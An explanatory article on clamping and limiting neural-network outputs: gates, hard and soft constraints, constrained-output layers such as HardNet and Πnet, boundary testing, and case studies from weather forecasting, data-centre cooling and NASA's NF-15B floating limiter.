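# Output Clamping and Boundary Testing for Neural Networks

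## What is output clamping, and why is it used on neural networks?

Output clamping forces a neural network's outputs into a fixed range before anything acts on them. The clamp leaves values inside the range unchanged and replaces any value outside it with the nearest permitted one. Engineers put clamps and related limits on networks that run cooling plants, control drones or forecast rain, because nothing in an ordinary network keeps its outputs to a sensible size. Boundary testing checks these limits by feeding in values at and around their edges and comparing the results with the specification.

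### Why a network's output can be any size

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its first layer takes in a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results go into a second layer of the same kind, and so on. Training adjusts the weights until the formula comes close to the right answers on a set of examples. When the network has to produce a quantity such as a voltage, its last layer is usually a plain weighted sum, which can take any value. The raw output is the number this layer produces before any limit applies.

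Suppose a tiny network computes y = 3 × ReLU(x) + 1 and was trained only on values of x between 0 and 10. Its output for those inputs lies between 1 and 31, but if a faulty sensor reports 1,000, the output is 3,001. Larger networks behave in much the same way. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved, for two-layer ReLU networks under simplifying assumptions, that predictions approach a straight line soon after the input leaves the range of the training data. Its experiments found the same behaviour at other depths and widths. If that line slopes, the size of the output grows without limit as the input moves further from the training data.

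Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, give the example of a network that turns camera images into voltages for a robot arm and then receives pixels brighter than any in its training set. They proved that for idealised, infinitely wide standard networks, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without bound. They also proved that one layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size, is enough to bound the expected output. But the bound depends on the training data and may be very loose, so an engineer can't use the theorem to guarantee that the arm never receives more than a chosen voltage, such as 12 volts.

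The output also doesn't show whether the input was unfamiliar. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a network performs the same operation on strange input as on familiar input, and the result looks like any other number.

Good test results do not show that a network is accurate outside its training range, because test data usually comes from that same range. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the sine function between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% of the average size of the true values within that range, and 155.9% over the next full period, from π to 3π. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges.

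Many different functions fit the same window. The sine and a certain ninth-degree polynomial differ by less than 0.01 anywhere between −π and π, yet at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues give an upper bound on how well any test inside the window can tell two candidate functions apart. Suppose the candidates typically differ by ε there, and the test uses n measurements with random noise of size σ. Then for at least one of them, the chance of identifying it correctly is at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 0.01, noise of 0.1 and 100 measurements, the bound is about 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A hundred times more data raises the bound to nearly 100%, but for two functions with a tenth of the gap, it is about 69% again.

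### The clamp and what it guarantees

The usual definition of the clamp is

clamp(y) = min(max(y, lower), upper)

where y is the raw output. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.clamp*, a function in a widely used neural-network library, gives the same formula. Suppose a network sets the temperature of the chilled water in a building's cooling plant, and the permitted range is 40 to 52 °F. A raw output of 47.3 passes through as 47.3. A raw output of 31 becomes max(31, 40) = 40, and then min(40, 52) = 40. A raw output of 900 survives the first step and comes out of the second as 52.

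The result always lies in range, provided the lower limit is no greater than the upper limit. For any y, max(y, lower) is at least the lower limit. Taking the minimum of that value and the upper limit gives a result that is at most the upper limit and still at least the lower one. This argument doesn't depend on the weights or the input, so the guarantee holds for all weights and inputs, including those produced by bad retraining or a broken sensor.

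The one exception in practice is NaN ("not a number"), a special value computers use for the results of meaningless operations such as zero divided by zero. Gimelshein deliberately made PyTorch's clamps pass NaN through in the source code change *make clamp_min/max use minimum/maximum kernels*, so clamps of this kind need a separate check for it.

The clamp does not provide a correct answer. If the right temperature was 44 and the raw output was 900, the plant gets 52, which is 8 degrees too warm. It would also get 52 from a raw output of 53, so the clamp hides how far the raw output was out of range. Nor does a clamp help with an in-range error, which is an output that satisfies every limit and is still wrong. For example, the sine network of Aguilar and colleagues eventually levels off beyond its window. Any constant between −1 and 1, the true range of the sine, has an error of at least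 100% over a full period on their measure, but a clamp at −1 and 1 would let all of these constants through.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this hard clamp from smooth ones such as tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1 along a curve with no sharp corners. Tanh also changes values that were already acceptable, turning 0.5 into 0.46, for example.

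### Clamping, rejecting and handing over

A clamp is one kind of limiter, a component that keeps a network's output within set limits whatever the network computes. A gate is another kind. It rejects an out-of-range output and substitutes a fallback, such as a default value, a simpler controller or a shutdown. The table compares a clamp with a gate whose fallback is a default of 44 °F.

| Raw output | Clamp sends | Gate sends |
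|---|---|---|
| 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| 52.4 | 52 | 44 |
| 900 | 52 | 44 |
| NaN | NaN | 44 |

Clamping is probably the better choice for 52.4, since the network's estimate is close to 52, the warmest water permitted. An output of 900 more likely comes from a dead sensor or a damaged file, in which case 52 is as arbitrary as any other number. The result in the last row depends on how the engineer writes the gate. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a gate that accepts only values between 40 and 52 rejects NaN, while a gate that rejects only values below 40 or above 52 lets it through.

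Rejecting a single unsafe command is often enough to keep a system safe. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) describes a small drone that has to stay inside a fenced area. A component called an enforcer passes each movement command that keeps the drone inside and replaces any other with a safe one, such as an order to hover. If the deadline is about to pass without a command, a timer triggers a second enforcer, which orders the drone to hover. In the trials, the checking software itself was the slow component, and the timer kept the drone inside the fence when a check overran.

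The third response is to hand control to a backup controller until the trouble ends. This suits cases where one odd output is a sign that many more will follow. The backup must be able to do the job, even if less well than the network, and the system needs a rule for when to return control to the network.

### Hard and soft constraints

All of these limiters enforce a hard constraint, a condition that every output meets by construction. A soft constraint is one that training only encourages. For example, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a weather model called AIFS. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, report that the raw output of an earlier version frequently included negative rainfall. As one remedy, they considered penalizing each output outside the physical limits during training.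 This soft constraint makes negative rain rarer, but it cannot rule it out on a day unlike those in the training data.

ECMWF chose a hard constraint and put a ReLU at the end of the network, so that any negative rainfall amount becomes zero. It had previously clipped negative rain to zero after the network had finished. That constrained the published rainfall figure just as strictly, but building the limit into the network also changes what the network learns. The same approach can tie two outputs together. Convective rain, which comes from rising warm air, can never exceed total rain, but the earlier version of the model predicted the two separately and often got more convective rain than total rain. The new version clamps its raw convective output to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by the total. If the raw value is 1.3 and the total is 4 millimetres, the model clamps the raw value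 to 1 and predicts 4 millimetres of convective rain.

### Where the limiter sits

ECMWF's limit is built into the network's last layer. OpenNN, an open-source library, offers such a layer, with a lower and an upper bound for each output. The layer has no trainable parameters, so training cannot change the bounds. But the model's configuration file stores both the bounds and the bounding method, which can be set to no bounding, so replacing the model file may also replace the limit.

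A limiter can also be a separate program between the network and the machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe a family of such limiters, which work without any knowledge of the controller's internal structure. Checking the limiter therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers need not repeat the check each time they retrain the network. De Niza and colleagues note that such an enforcer is small enough for exhaustive verification, a proof that covers every case, whereas exhaustive methods do not scale to whole real-life systems. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a limiter is no substitute for having some confidence in the controller.

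Finally, the device that receives the command can apply its own limits. Of the three placements, only this one can catch a command that was corrupted on its way from the computer.

A limiter is itself software and can contain mistakes. Boundary-value testing is the basic way to check that it meets its specification. For a range of 40 to 52 in steps of 0.1, a tester would try 39.9, 40.0, 40.1, 51.9, 52.0 and 52.1, and compare each result with the expected one. A gate that wrongly rejects 52 would fail only the 52.0 test. Careful testers also try NaN, infinity and reversed limits. If someone enters 52 as the lower limit and 40 as the upper, PyTorch's clamp returns 40 for every ordinary number. Hobbs and colleagues apply the two limits in the opposite order, which normally gives the same result but would return 52 every time here. These tests cannot show whether 52 was the right limit to choose.

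### Layered limits in data-centre cooling

Google's cooling controller for its data centres combines most of these ideas. Google (2016) reported that the first version cut cooling energy by 40 percent. In that version, networks made recommendations and human operators carried them out. Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would not break the operating constraints.

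Two years later the company let the system act directly, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, and networks predict the energy use for different combinations of settings. The software discards any combination in which it has low confidence, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use that also satisfies the operators' constraints. It sends the chosen settings from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own list of constraints. If the system violates a constraint, control moves automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. The site's older rule-based controls are the fallback, and operators can switch to them at any time. Google also restricted the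 system to a narrower operating range than it might have, which reduced the savings, though they still averaged around 30 percent. Gamble and Gao do not report how often any of the safeguards had to act, so their account describes the design but provides little evidence of how much each layer contributes.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) later described a similar algorithm in much more detail, as used in two commercial buildings. The algorithm controlled 12 settings, including the chilled-water temperature, which could range from 40 to 52 °F. At each step, the software generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, all of which met 59 constraints on the settings, and the networks only ranked them. A wild prediction could therefore lead to a poor choice from the list, but never to a setting outside it.

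Another 24 constraints applied to future sensor readings, such as a water temperature that had to stay under 45 °F. These constraints fit neither label neatly. The software discarded every action that the networks predicted would break one, with a margin for uncertainty. The constraints held only if the predictions were right, and Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that they would always hold. The building's own management system then ran its safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment.

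The two buildings saved about 9 and 13 percent compared with the rule-based controllers from Trane, which supplied the management system. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such savings figures are not always directly comparable. The limits on Google's original system work the same way whether or not it used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from the results of its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

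The limits caused some of the trouble in the two buildings. Facility managers had never had to specify their constraints so precisely, and at some steps the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. The software then returned control to the rule-based controller. At other times, the team noticed that this older controller was taking actions that the new one was forbidden to take, and they worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

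## How is a limit built into a network, and what does it cost?

A limit keeps a network's outputs in range, but it can also move wrong answers closer to the truth or good ones further from it. If the limit is active during training, it also changes what the network learns.

### When a limit reduces the error

Suppose the permitted range is 0 to 10 and the correct answer, or target, is 9. A raw output of 14 has an error of 5. The clamp replaces it with 10, and the error falls to 1. Lowering the output from 14 to 10 brings it closer to any target between 0 and 10.

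The same is true of networks with several outputs. A clamp is a simple case of a projection, which replaces a point outside a permitted set with the nearest point in the set. The set must be closed, meaning it includes its edges, and convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays in the set, as it does in a disc but not in a ring.

Let y be the raw output, p its projection onto the set, and t the target, which is in the set. The claim is that p is at least as close to t as y is.

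1. Every point on the line from p to t has the form p + s(t − p), with s between 0 and 1, and lies in the set because the set is convex. No point in the set is closer to y than p, so |y − p|² ≤ |y − p − s(t − p)|².
2. Multiplying out the right-hand side and simplifying gives 2(y − p)·(t − p) ≤ s|t − p|² for every s above 0. Since s can be arbitrarily small, (y − p)·(t − p) cannot be positive.
3. Therefore |y − t|² = |y − p|² + |p − t|² − 2(y − p)·(t − p) ≥ |y − p|² + |p − t|², and so |p − t| ≤ |y − t|.

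*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) proves the same result using the triangle with corners y, p and t. The angle at p is at least 90 degrees, so the opposite side, from y to t, is the longest.

The proof fails if the target lies outside the permitted set. Suppose an engineer sets the upper limit at 10, but the right answer is sometimes 12. If the raw output is 13, the clamp lowers it to 10, which increases the error from 1 to 2. The clamp also lowers a correct output of 12 to 10, so training cannot remove the error.

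It can also fail if the set is not convex. Suppose a vehicle can use positions from 0 to 10, except those between 3 and 7, which an obstacle blocks. If the target is 7.5 and the raw output is 4.8, the nearest permitted position is 3, and moving the output there increases the error from 2.7 to 4.5.

### Why a clamp can stall training

Training software measures the error on each example with a loss function, such as the squared error. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. With a clamp at the end of the network, the gradient for a weight is a product of three slopes:

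(slope of the loss) × (slope of the clamp) × (slope of the raw output as the weight changes)

The clamp's slope is 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. If the target is 9 and the raw output is 14, the clamped output is 10 and the loss has a slope of 2 × (10 − 9) = 2. Multiplying this by the clamp's slope of 0 gives a gradient of 0, so the example produces no correction. Lowering the raw output from 14 to 13.9 would bring it closer to the target, but the clamped output would still be 10 and the loss would not change. The ReLU at the end of ECMWF's weather model has the same flat region for negative rainfall.

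In practice, training that stalls on one example often resumes because other examples change the same weights. Min and Azizan trained a tiny network whose second output had to stay at or below 0.9, starting from weights that broke this limit. With a single training example and small adjustments, training got stuck at a point where the gradient was zero. It escaped when they added a second example or made the adjustments ten times larger. They argue that such stalls are rare in ordinary training, which averages over many examples. The risk is probably highest when most raw outputs start far out of range. For that case, they suggest running the first rounds of training without the limit, optionally with a penalty to bring the outputs into range.

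### Clamping after training, clamping during training, and smooth curves

An engineer can avoid the flat region by training without the clamp and adding it afterwards. Every example then produces a full correction, and changing the limits doesn't require retraining. If the training targets all lie within a convex set of permitted values, projecting an output onto that set after training never moves it further from its target, as proved above.

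But many networks learn by minimising a cost function, with no list of correct answers to copy. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the cost is lowest at x + 2, has another low point at x − 2, and the output may not exceed x. If x is 5, a network trained without the limit learns to output 7. The clamp changes this to 5, but the best permitted output is 3. Clamping has halved the distance to the best permitted output, consistent with the proof that it can't increase that distance, yet 5 is still a poor choice. If the cost keeps falling as the output grows, training without the limit breaks down because the output grows forever.

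Grontas and colleagues measured the difference on a problem in which a network chooses 100 numbers to minimise an objective, subject to 50 equations and 50 inequalities. They trained one network with penalties and imposed the limits only afterwards. Its average objective value was 2.2% above the optimum. A second network, trained with the limits in place for about the same time, 8 seconds, came within 0.2% of the optimum. Training for 50 seconds brought the second network within 0.07%, while more training did not improve the first.

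Clamping during training therefore tends to give better decisions, but it introduces the flat region and makes training take longer. On a similar problem, Min and Azizan needed 1,344 seconds to train a network with its limits in place and 78 seconds to train a plain one.

A scaled sigmoid is a smooth alternative. For the range 0 to 10 it is

output = 10 / (1 + e^(−y))

where y is the raw output. Its slope is never exactly zero, so in principle every example produces some correction. But at a raw output of 14 the slope is about 0.000008, which is too small to be of much use. The curve also never reaches the ends of the range. An output of 9.9 needs a raw value of about 4.6, 9.99 needs about 6.9, and 10 would need an infinite one. This is a real drawback when the best answer is often at the limit, such as a valve that should be fully open. Like tanh, the sigmoid also alters acceptable values,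 turning a raw 5 into 9.93, so an engineer can't add it to a finished network.

### Limits that tie outputs together

A sigmoid or a clamp on each output keeps that output within its own range. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* that these functions do not extend to more complicated limits, such as those that involve several outputs at once or change with the input. For example, two pumps may share a power supply whose capacity depends on the temperature.

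For linear limits, the nearest permitted point is the solution of this problem:

minimise |z − f(x)| subject to A(x)z ≤ b(x)

Here f(x) is the raw output for input x. Each row of the matrix A(x) describes a weighted sum of the outputs, and b(x) contains the upper limits on those sums. If there is only one limit, a·z ≤ b, the solution is a short formula:

z = f − a × ReLU(a·f − b) / |a|²

Suppose the two pumps may draw at most 10 kilowatts in total and the raw output is (8, 6). The excess is 4, a is (1, 1) and |a|² is 2, so the formula subtracts 2 from each pump's output and gives (6, 4). Two or more limits generally have no such formula, so software has to search for the nearest allowed point separately for every input.

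Min and Azizan avoid the search by giving up on the nearest point. Their layer, HardNet, computes

output = f + A⁺[ReLU(l − Af) − ReLU(Af − u)]

where l and u are the lower and upper limits on the sums, and A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is a matrix that converts a required change in the sums into a change in the outputs. The formula works if some output satisfies all the limits and the rows of A are linearly independent, which means that no row is a combination of the others. It follows that A can't have more rows than the network has outputs.

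Suppose the first pump also has its own limit of 5 kilowatts, and the raw output is (4, 10). The rows of A are (1, 1) for the total and (1, 0) for the first pump. The total is 14, which is 4 too high, but the first pump is within its limit, so HardNet keeps it at 4 and subtracts the whole excess from the second, returning (4, 6).

HardNet does not return the nearest permitted point, (2, 8), so the proof about projections does not apply to it. If the target is (1, 9), HardNet increases the raw output's error from 3.2 to 4.2, whereas the nearest point would reduce it to 1.4.

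The condition on the rows fails in any design that gives each output its own range and adds one shared limit. If the second pump gets its own limit of 7 kilowatts, for example, there are three rows and only two outputs, so AAᵀ has no inverse. A more general definition of A⁺ exists for such cases, but it gives (3.67, 6.67), which still exceeds the shared limit by a third of a kilowatt.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced CAffNet to remove the restriction. For every small group of limits, the software finds a point that meets that group exactly. It then discards the points that break any other limit and keeps the one closest to the raw output. With three limits and two pumps, there are six groups. In the simplest version of the method, only (5, 5) and (3, 7) pass, and the software keeps (3, 7) because it is closer to the raw output of (4, 10). The network can also learn to shift these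 points along an edge of the permitted region if a different point on the edge suits the task better. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one point always passes if the limits don't contradict one another. However, the number of groups grows quickly, reaching 616,665 with 20 limits and 10 outputs.

### Curved limits, iteration and rays

Πnet finds the allowed point nearest the raw output, for any convex set that splits into two parts that are each easy to project onto. One part is usually a set of equations and the other a box of ranges. For the pumps, the box holds the ranges for each pump and for the total, and the equation sets the total equal to the sum of the two pumps. The software projects onto each part in turn, with a correction at each step that steers the sequence towards the nearest point. It stops after a set number of steps. The equations then hold exactly but the inequalities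 hold only approximately, so the total might slightly exceed its limit, at 10.0004 kilowatts.

An error of this size is often harmless, and an engineer can allow for it by setting the limit at 9.99. But this margin is only as reliable as the estimate of the largest violation, and the size of that violation depends on the number of steps. Grontas and colleagues found that running more steps after training than during it steadily reduced the violations without raising the cost.

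HardNet++, by Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extends the HardNet formula to curved limits, including those that are not convex. It replaces each limit with a straight-line approximation at the current point, takes a step, and repeats:

next y = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y)

Here J contains the slopes of the limits, r(y) is the amount by which y breaks each one, and I is the identity matrix. The small number ε damps the step. Without it, each step has to run parallel to the limits that y already satisfies, and the sequence can get stuck. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks exponentially if the limits are smooth enough and their slopes don't vanish while a violation remains. An obstacle can break this condition. If the only limit is an elliptical obstacle and y is at its centre, all the slopes are zero and the method does not move y.

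*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid the flat region. The method draws a ray from a fixed anchor point inside a convex set to the raw output. If the raw output is outside the set, the method first pulls it back along the ray to the edge. It then multiplies the distance from the anchor by a factor that is always below 1 and rises towards 1 as the raw output gets further away.

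For the range 0 to 10, take an anchor of 5 and the factor 0.5 + 0.5d² / (d² + 25), where d is the distance from the anchor to the raw output. A raw output of 14 becomes 9.41 and one of 24 becomes 9.84. Because the two results differ, the training loss is lower for 14 than for 24 when the target is 9. The slope at 14 is about 0.1, far more than the scaled sigmoid's, though it too approaches zero far from the anchor. Like the sigmoid, the method also never reaches the edge of the range and changes acceptable values. For example, a raw 9 becomes 7.78. Schneider and Kuhn therefore recommend it for training but not for correcting finished networks.

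ConstraintNet (Brosowsky et al., 2021) outputs a weighted average of the corners of the permitted region. The network produces the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. If two pumps may together draw up to 10 kilowatts, the corners are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give (5, 3). The average cannot leave a convex region. For a single output with limits of 0 and 10, the method is the same as the scaled sigmoid. Its weakness is the number of corners, which exceeds a million when 20 outputs each have their own range.

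The table compares the six methods. "Exact" leaves aside rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

| Method | Limits it handles | Satisfaction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstraintNet | Convex regions with known corners | Exact | One weight per corner |
| HardNet | Linear, with independent rows | Exact | One matrix calculation per input |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear limits | Exact | Number of groups to try |
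| Πnet | Convex | Equations exact, inequalities to a tolerance | Repeated steps, typically 50 in its tests |
| HardNet++ | Curved, convex or not | To a tolerance, under conditions | Repeated steps, 500 in its test |
| Soft-Radial Projection | Convex, with an interior | Exact, but never reaches the edge | An anchor point for each region |

All six methods can handle limits that change with the input, but the extra work varies by method. For Soft-Radial Projection, a new region may need a new anchor point. Rashwan and colleagues note that methods of this type usually find this point with a conventional solver, which tends to take longer than the rest of the calculation.

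### What the experiments found

Min and Azizan tested whether limits improve accuracy where a network has no training data. The networks had to learn a curve over the range −2 to 2 that stays above or below set boundaries. In one version, all 50 training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2, and in the other, the training data spanned the whole range. The comparison included DC3, an earlier method that reduces violations with a fixed number of small corrections.

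| Method | Error, partial data | Largest violation, partial data | Error, full data | Largest violation, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Penalty only | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

With partial data, HardNet's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the plain network's, because the boundaries supplied information about the curve that the data lacked. With full data this advantage disappeared, and HardNet's error was slightly higher than the others'. HardNet still had no violations, while the plain network violated a boundary by as much as 0.73 even with full data. The layer increased the time to process 401 test points from 0.14 to 0.88 milliseconds.

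Zhao and colleagues also compared their method, CAffNet, with a network trained with penalties, which are a soft constraint. They report that CAffNet had no violations and a 73% lower mean squared error.

Much of this research aims to replace slow optimisation programs. Min and Azizan tested several networks on a problem with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet met all the limits and came within about 1.3% of the result from IPOPT, a conventional solver, in 6.7 milliseconds instead of 1,182. DC3 also met all the limits, but its result was 12% worse than IPOPT's. The penalty-trained network missed all 50 equations by small amounts. The plain network reached an objective value far below the true optimum, which is possible only by breaking the limits.

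Grontas and colleagues tested problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. IPOPT took about 10 seconds per problem and Πnet took 0.006 seconds. For a batch of 1,024 problems, IPOPT took almost three hours and Πnet took 0.28 seconds. They counted an answer as good if it violated no limit by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of the optimum. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of test problems. DC3 was faster than Πnet, but its violations on the large problems were too big for practical use.

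The advantage depends on the problem, though. For small problems with a convex objective, a conventional solver that reused its earlier calculations took 0.0006 seconds, about a ninth of Πnet's time. Solvers also need no training.

Curved limits are harder to build in. Goertzen and colleagues used a network to plan ten steps for a wheeled vehicle that had to get around an elliptical obstacle. The plan had 50 variables and 80 constraints, including 30 equations that describe how the vehicle moves. Over 100 starting positions, the average objective value was 1.4% above the optimum for HardNet++, 13.6% for DC3 and 24.8% for a network trained with penalties. The largest violation of the obstacle limit was 0.006 for HardNet++, 0.066 for DC3 and 0.045 for the penalty network.

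However, even after 500 steps, HardNet++ missed one of the motion equations by 0.058, while DC3 satisfied them all exactly. HardNet++'s commands to the vehicle also exceeded their allowed range by up to 0.01. Clamping the commands after the last step would remove that excess, but the planned positions would then no longer match the commands. Goertzen and colleagues do not report run times, which matter for a method that solves a system of 80 equations 500 times per plan.

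The evidence on flat regions is mixed. Schneider and Kuhn trained networks to divide money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each, and scored them by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its variability. Soft-Radial Projection scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for nearest-point projection and 0.46 for HardNet. The limits form 12 rows for 11 outputs, more than HardNet's formula allows, so they tested an adapted version of HardNet with an extra correction. RAYEN, which pulls outputs back along a ray but stops at the edge, scored 0.60 even though it also has a flat region. Each score is an average of five training runs, and scores for the same method typically varied by 0.06 to 0.21 between runs, so Soft-Radial Projection's lead over RAYEN is not large.

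In a second test, the networks distributed vehicles among 150 zones of a city to serve as many ride requests as possible. Nearest-point projection served 72% of the demand, while every other method, including RAYEN, HardNet and DC3, served 84%. Soft-Radial Projection and RAYEN took less than a millisecond per decision, and the others took more than 10 milliseconds. Schneider and Kuhn attribute nearest-point projection's weak result to lost gradients. But Πnet also projects to the nearest point, and Grontas and colleagues trained it to within a fraction of a percent of the optimum, so the flat region evidently harms results more in some problems than in others.

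### What universal approximation guarantees

A large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set of inputs. This property is called universal approximation, and building a limit into the network could destroy it. For example, a network whose last layer always outputs 5 stays within the range 0 to 10, but it can represent only that constant function.

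Min and Azizan prove that HardNet keeps the property for every function that satisfies the limits. The core of the proof is an inequality:

(error after the layer) ≤ K × (error before the layer), with K = 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖

The double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The limited network is within 0.01 of the target function if the unlimited network is within 0.01/K of it, and the classical theorems show that such an unlimited network exists. For a projection to the nearest point, K is 1, by the proof at the start of this section. For the two pumps with HardNet, K is about 6.2. If two rows of A are almost parallel, such as (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), K is about 401. The theorem still holds, but the unlimited network may have to be far more accurate to guarantee the same final error.

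Zhao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for CAffNet, and Schneider and Kuhn prove one for Soft-Radial Projection. The outputs of a Soft-Radial Projection layer never reach the edge of the permitted set, but they can get as close as desired, which is enough for an approximation.

All these theorems prove that suitable weights exist. They don't establish how large the network must be, how much data it needs, or whether training will find those weights. They also cover only functions that satisfy the limits, so they don't help if a limit excludes the right answer. Min and Azizan proved universal approximation for nearest-point projection onto any convex set, so in the ride-sharing test, some network with that layer can come as close as desired to the decisions that served 84% of the demand, but the trained network served 72%.

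## When must a limit cover speed, duration and accumulated change?

A clamp checks each output on its own, so a harmful sequence can pass every check. For example, suppose a limiter allows each output to exceed the previous one by at most 1%. After 70 upward steps, the output is 1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.01 times its starting value, and after 140 it is about four times. A controller that updates 80 times a second can double its output in about 0.9 seconds.

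### Rate, persistence and cumulative limits

A rate limit caps how fast an output may change:

|u(n) − u(n−1)| ≤ R × Δt

Here u(n) is the output at step n, Δt is the time between steps, and R is the fastest permitted change per second. A persistence limit caps how long a condition may last, such as the number of steps in a row that an output may press against another limit. A cumulative limit caps the total change from a fixed reference value:

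|u(n) − u(ref)| ≤ C

Suppose a network sets a valve once a second, anywhere from 0 to 100% open. A range limit alone allows the valve to jump from 0 to 100% in one step. A rate limit of 2 percentage points per second spreads that movement over 50 seconds. If a persistence limit also hands control to a fallback after 5 consecutive seconds at the maximum rate, the valve stops at 10%. But a valve that opens by 1.9 points per second never reaches the rate limit, so the persistence count never starts, and the valve is fully open after 53 seconds. A cumulative limit of 20 points from the last setting an operator approved would stop it in the eleventh second.

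The reference value has to stay fixed. If the software resets it to the current setting at the start of each adjustment, every adjustment can add another 20 points. If the concern is wear, the limit should apply to total movement, regardless of direction. A valve that opens by 5 points and closes again a hundred times ends where it began, but it has moved 1,000 points in total.

### Hardovers on NASA's F-15

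In 2006, NASA pilots flew a heavily modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with neural networks that kept learning during the flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, pilots and engineers on the project, explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the aim was to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. Three networks added corrections to the roll, pitch and yaw commands. The team simulated damage either by locking one stabilator (one of the two movable horizontal tail surfaces) or by changing how the canards (small wings ahead of the main wing) responded to the angle of the oncoming air.

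The networks ran on a single computer with no duplicate to check it, whereas the aircraft's main flight control system had four channels. The main concern was therefore a hardover, a fault that quickly drives a command to an extreme and holds it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the safeguards. The pilot required that disengaging the networks change the aircraft's acceleration from steady flight by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

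NASA first relied on state limits, which apply to the controlled system rather than to the command sent to it. A monitor checked quantities such as the aircraft's angles, rotation rates, acceleration, speed and altitude. If any left its permitted range, the monitor disengaged the networks and returned control to the conventional system. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. Larson and colleagues considered both responses unacceptable. A new monitor, the floating limiter, held the excursion to about 2.3 g.

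A state limit of this kind reacts only after a bad command has begun to move the aircraft. A lower threshold would have tripped sooner, but it would probably have interrupted the 4 g turns in the test plan. An ordinary rate limit on the command would have acted earlier, but it would have slowed the small, quick corrections that an unstable aircraft needs. NASA also required that the networks be able to move the control surfaces at their maximum speed.

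### How the floating limiter works

The floating limiter lets each network's command move quickly within a narrow window, but the window itself can move only slowly. It applies the following steps to each command.

1. The limiter keeps an upper and a lower bound around the command. Between these bounds, the command may change at any speed.
2. The window moves to stay centred on the command, but no faster than a set drift rate.
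3. If the command reaches a bound, the limiter clamps it there at once.
4. A persistence counter starts, and the limiter sends the network a signal to stop learning.
5. If the command stays at the bound until the counter reaches its limit, the limiter disengages the networks and the conventional controls take over.
6. A separate pair of fixed outer bounds, the range limit, triggers disengagement immediately if the command crosses either of them.

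Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the rule for the upper bound in the simplified design they tested in simulation:

upper bound = min(command + w, previous upper bound + D × Δt)

where w is the distance from the command to the edge of the window and D is the drift rate. The lower bound mirrors this rule. The table shows a hardover with w = 10, a drift of 2 per step and a persistence limit of 3 steps.

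| Step | Raw output | Upper bound | Command sent | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | 16 | Fallback takes over | 3 |

The flight controls receive 12 and 14 instead of 100, and then the networks are off. If the raw output had dropped back inside the window at step 3, the counter would have returned to zero and the network would have stayed on. Napolitano and colleagues added the counter to avoid many needless disengagements.

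The networks adjust their weights in response to the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual motion. While the limiter is holding a command back, that difference may persist whatever the networks do. Continued learning could then push the raw output further out of range, which the signal to stop learning probably prevents.

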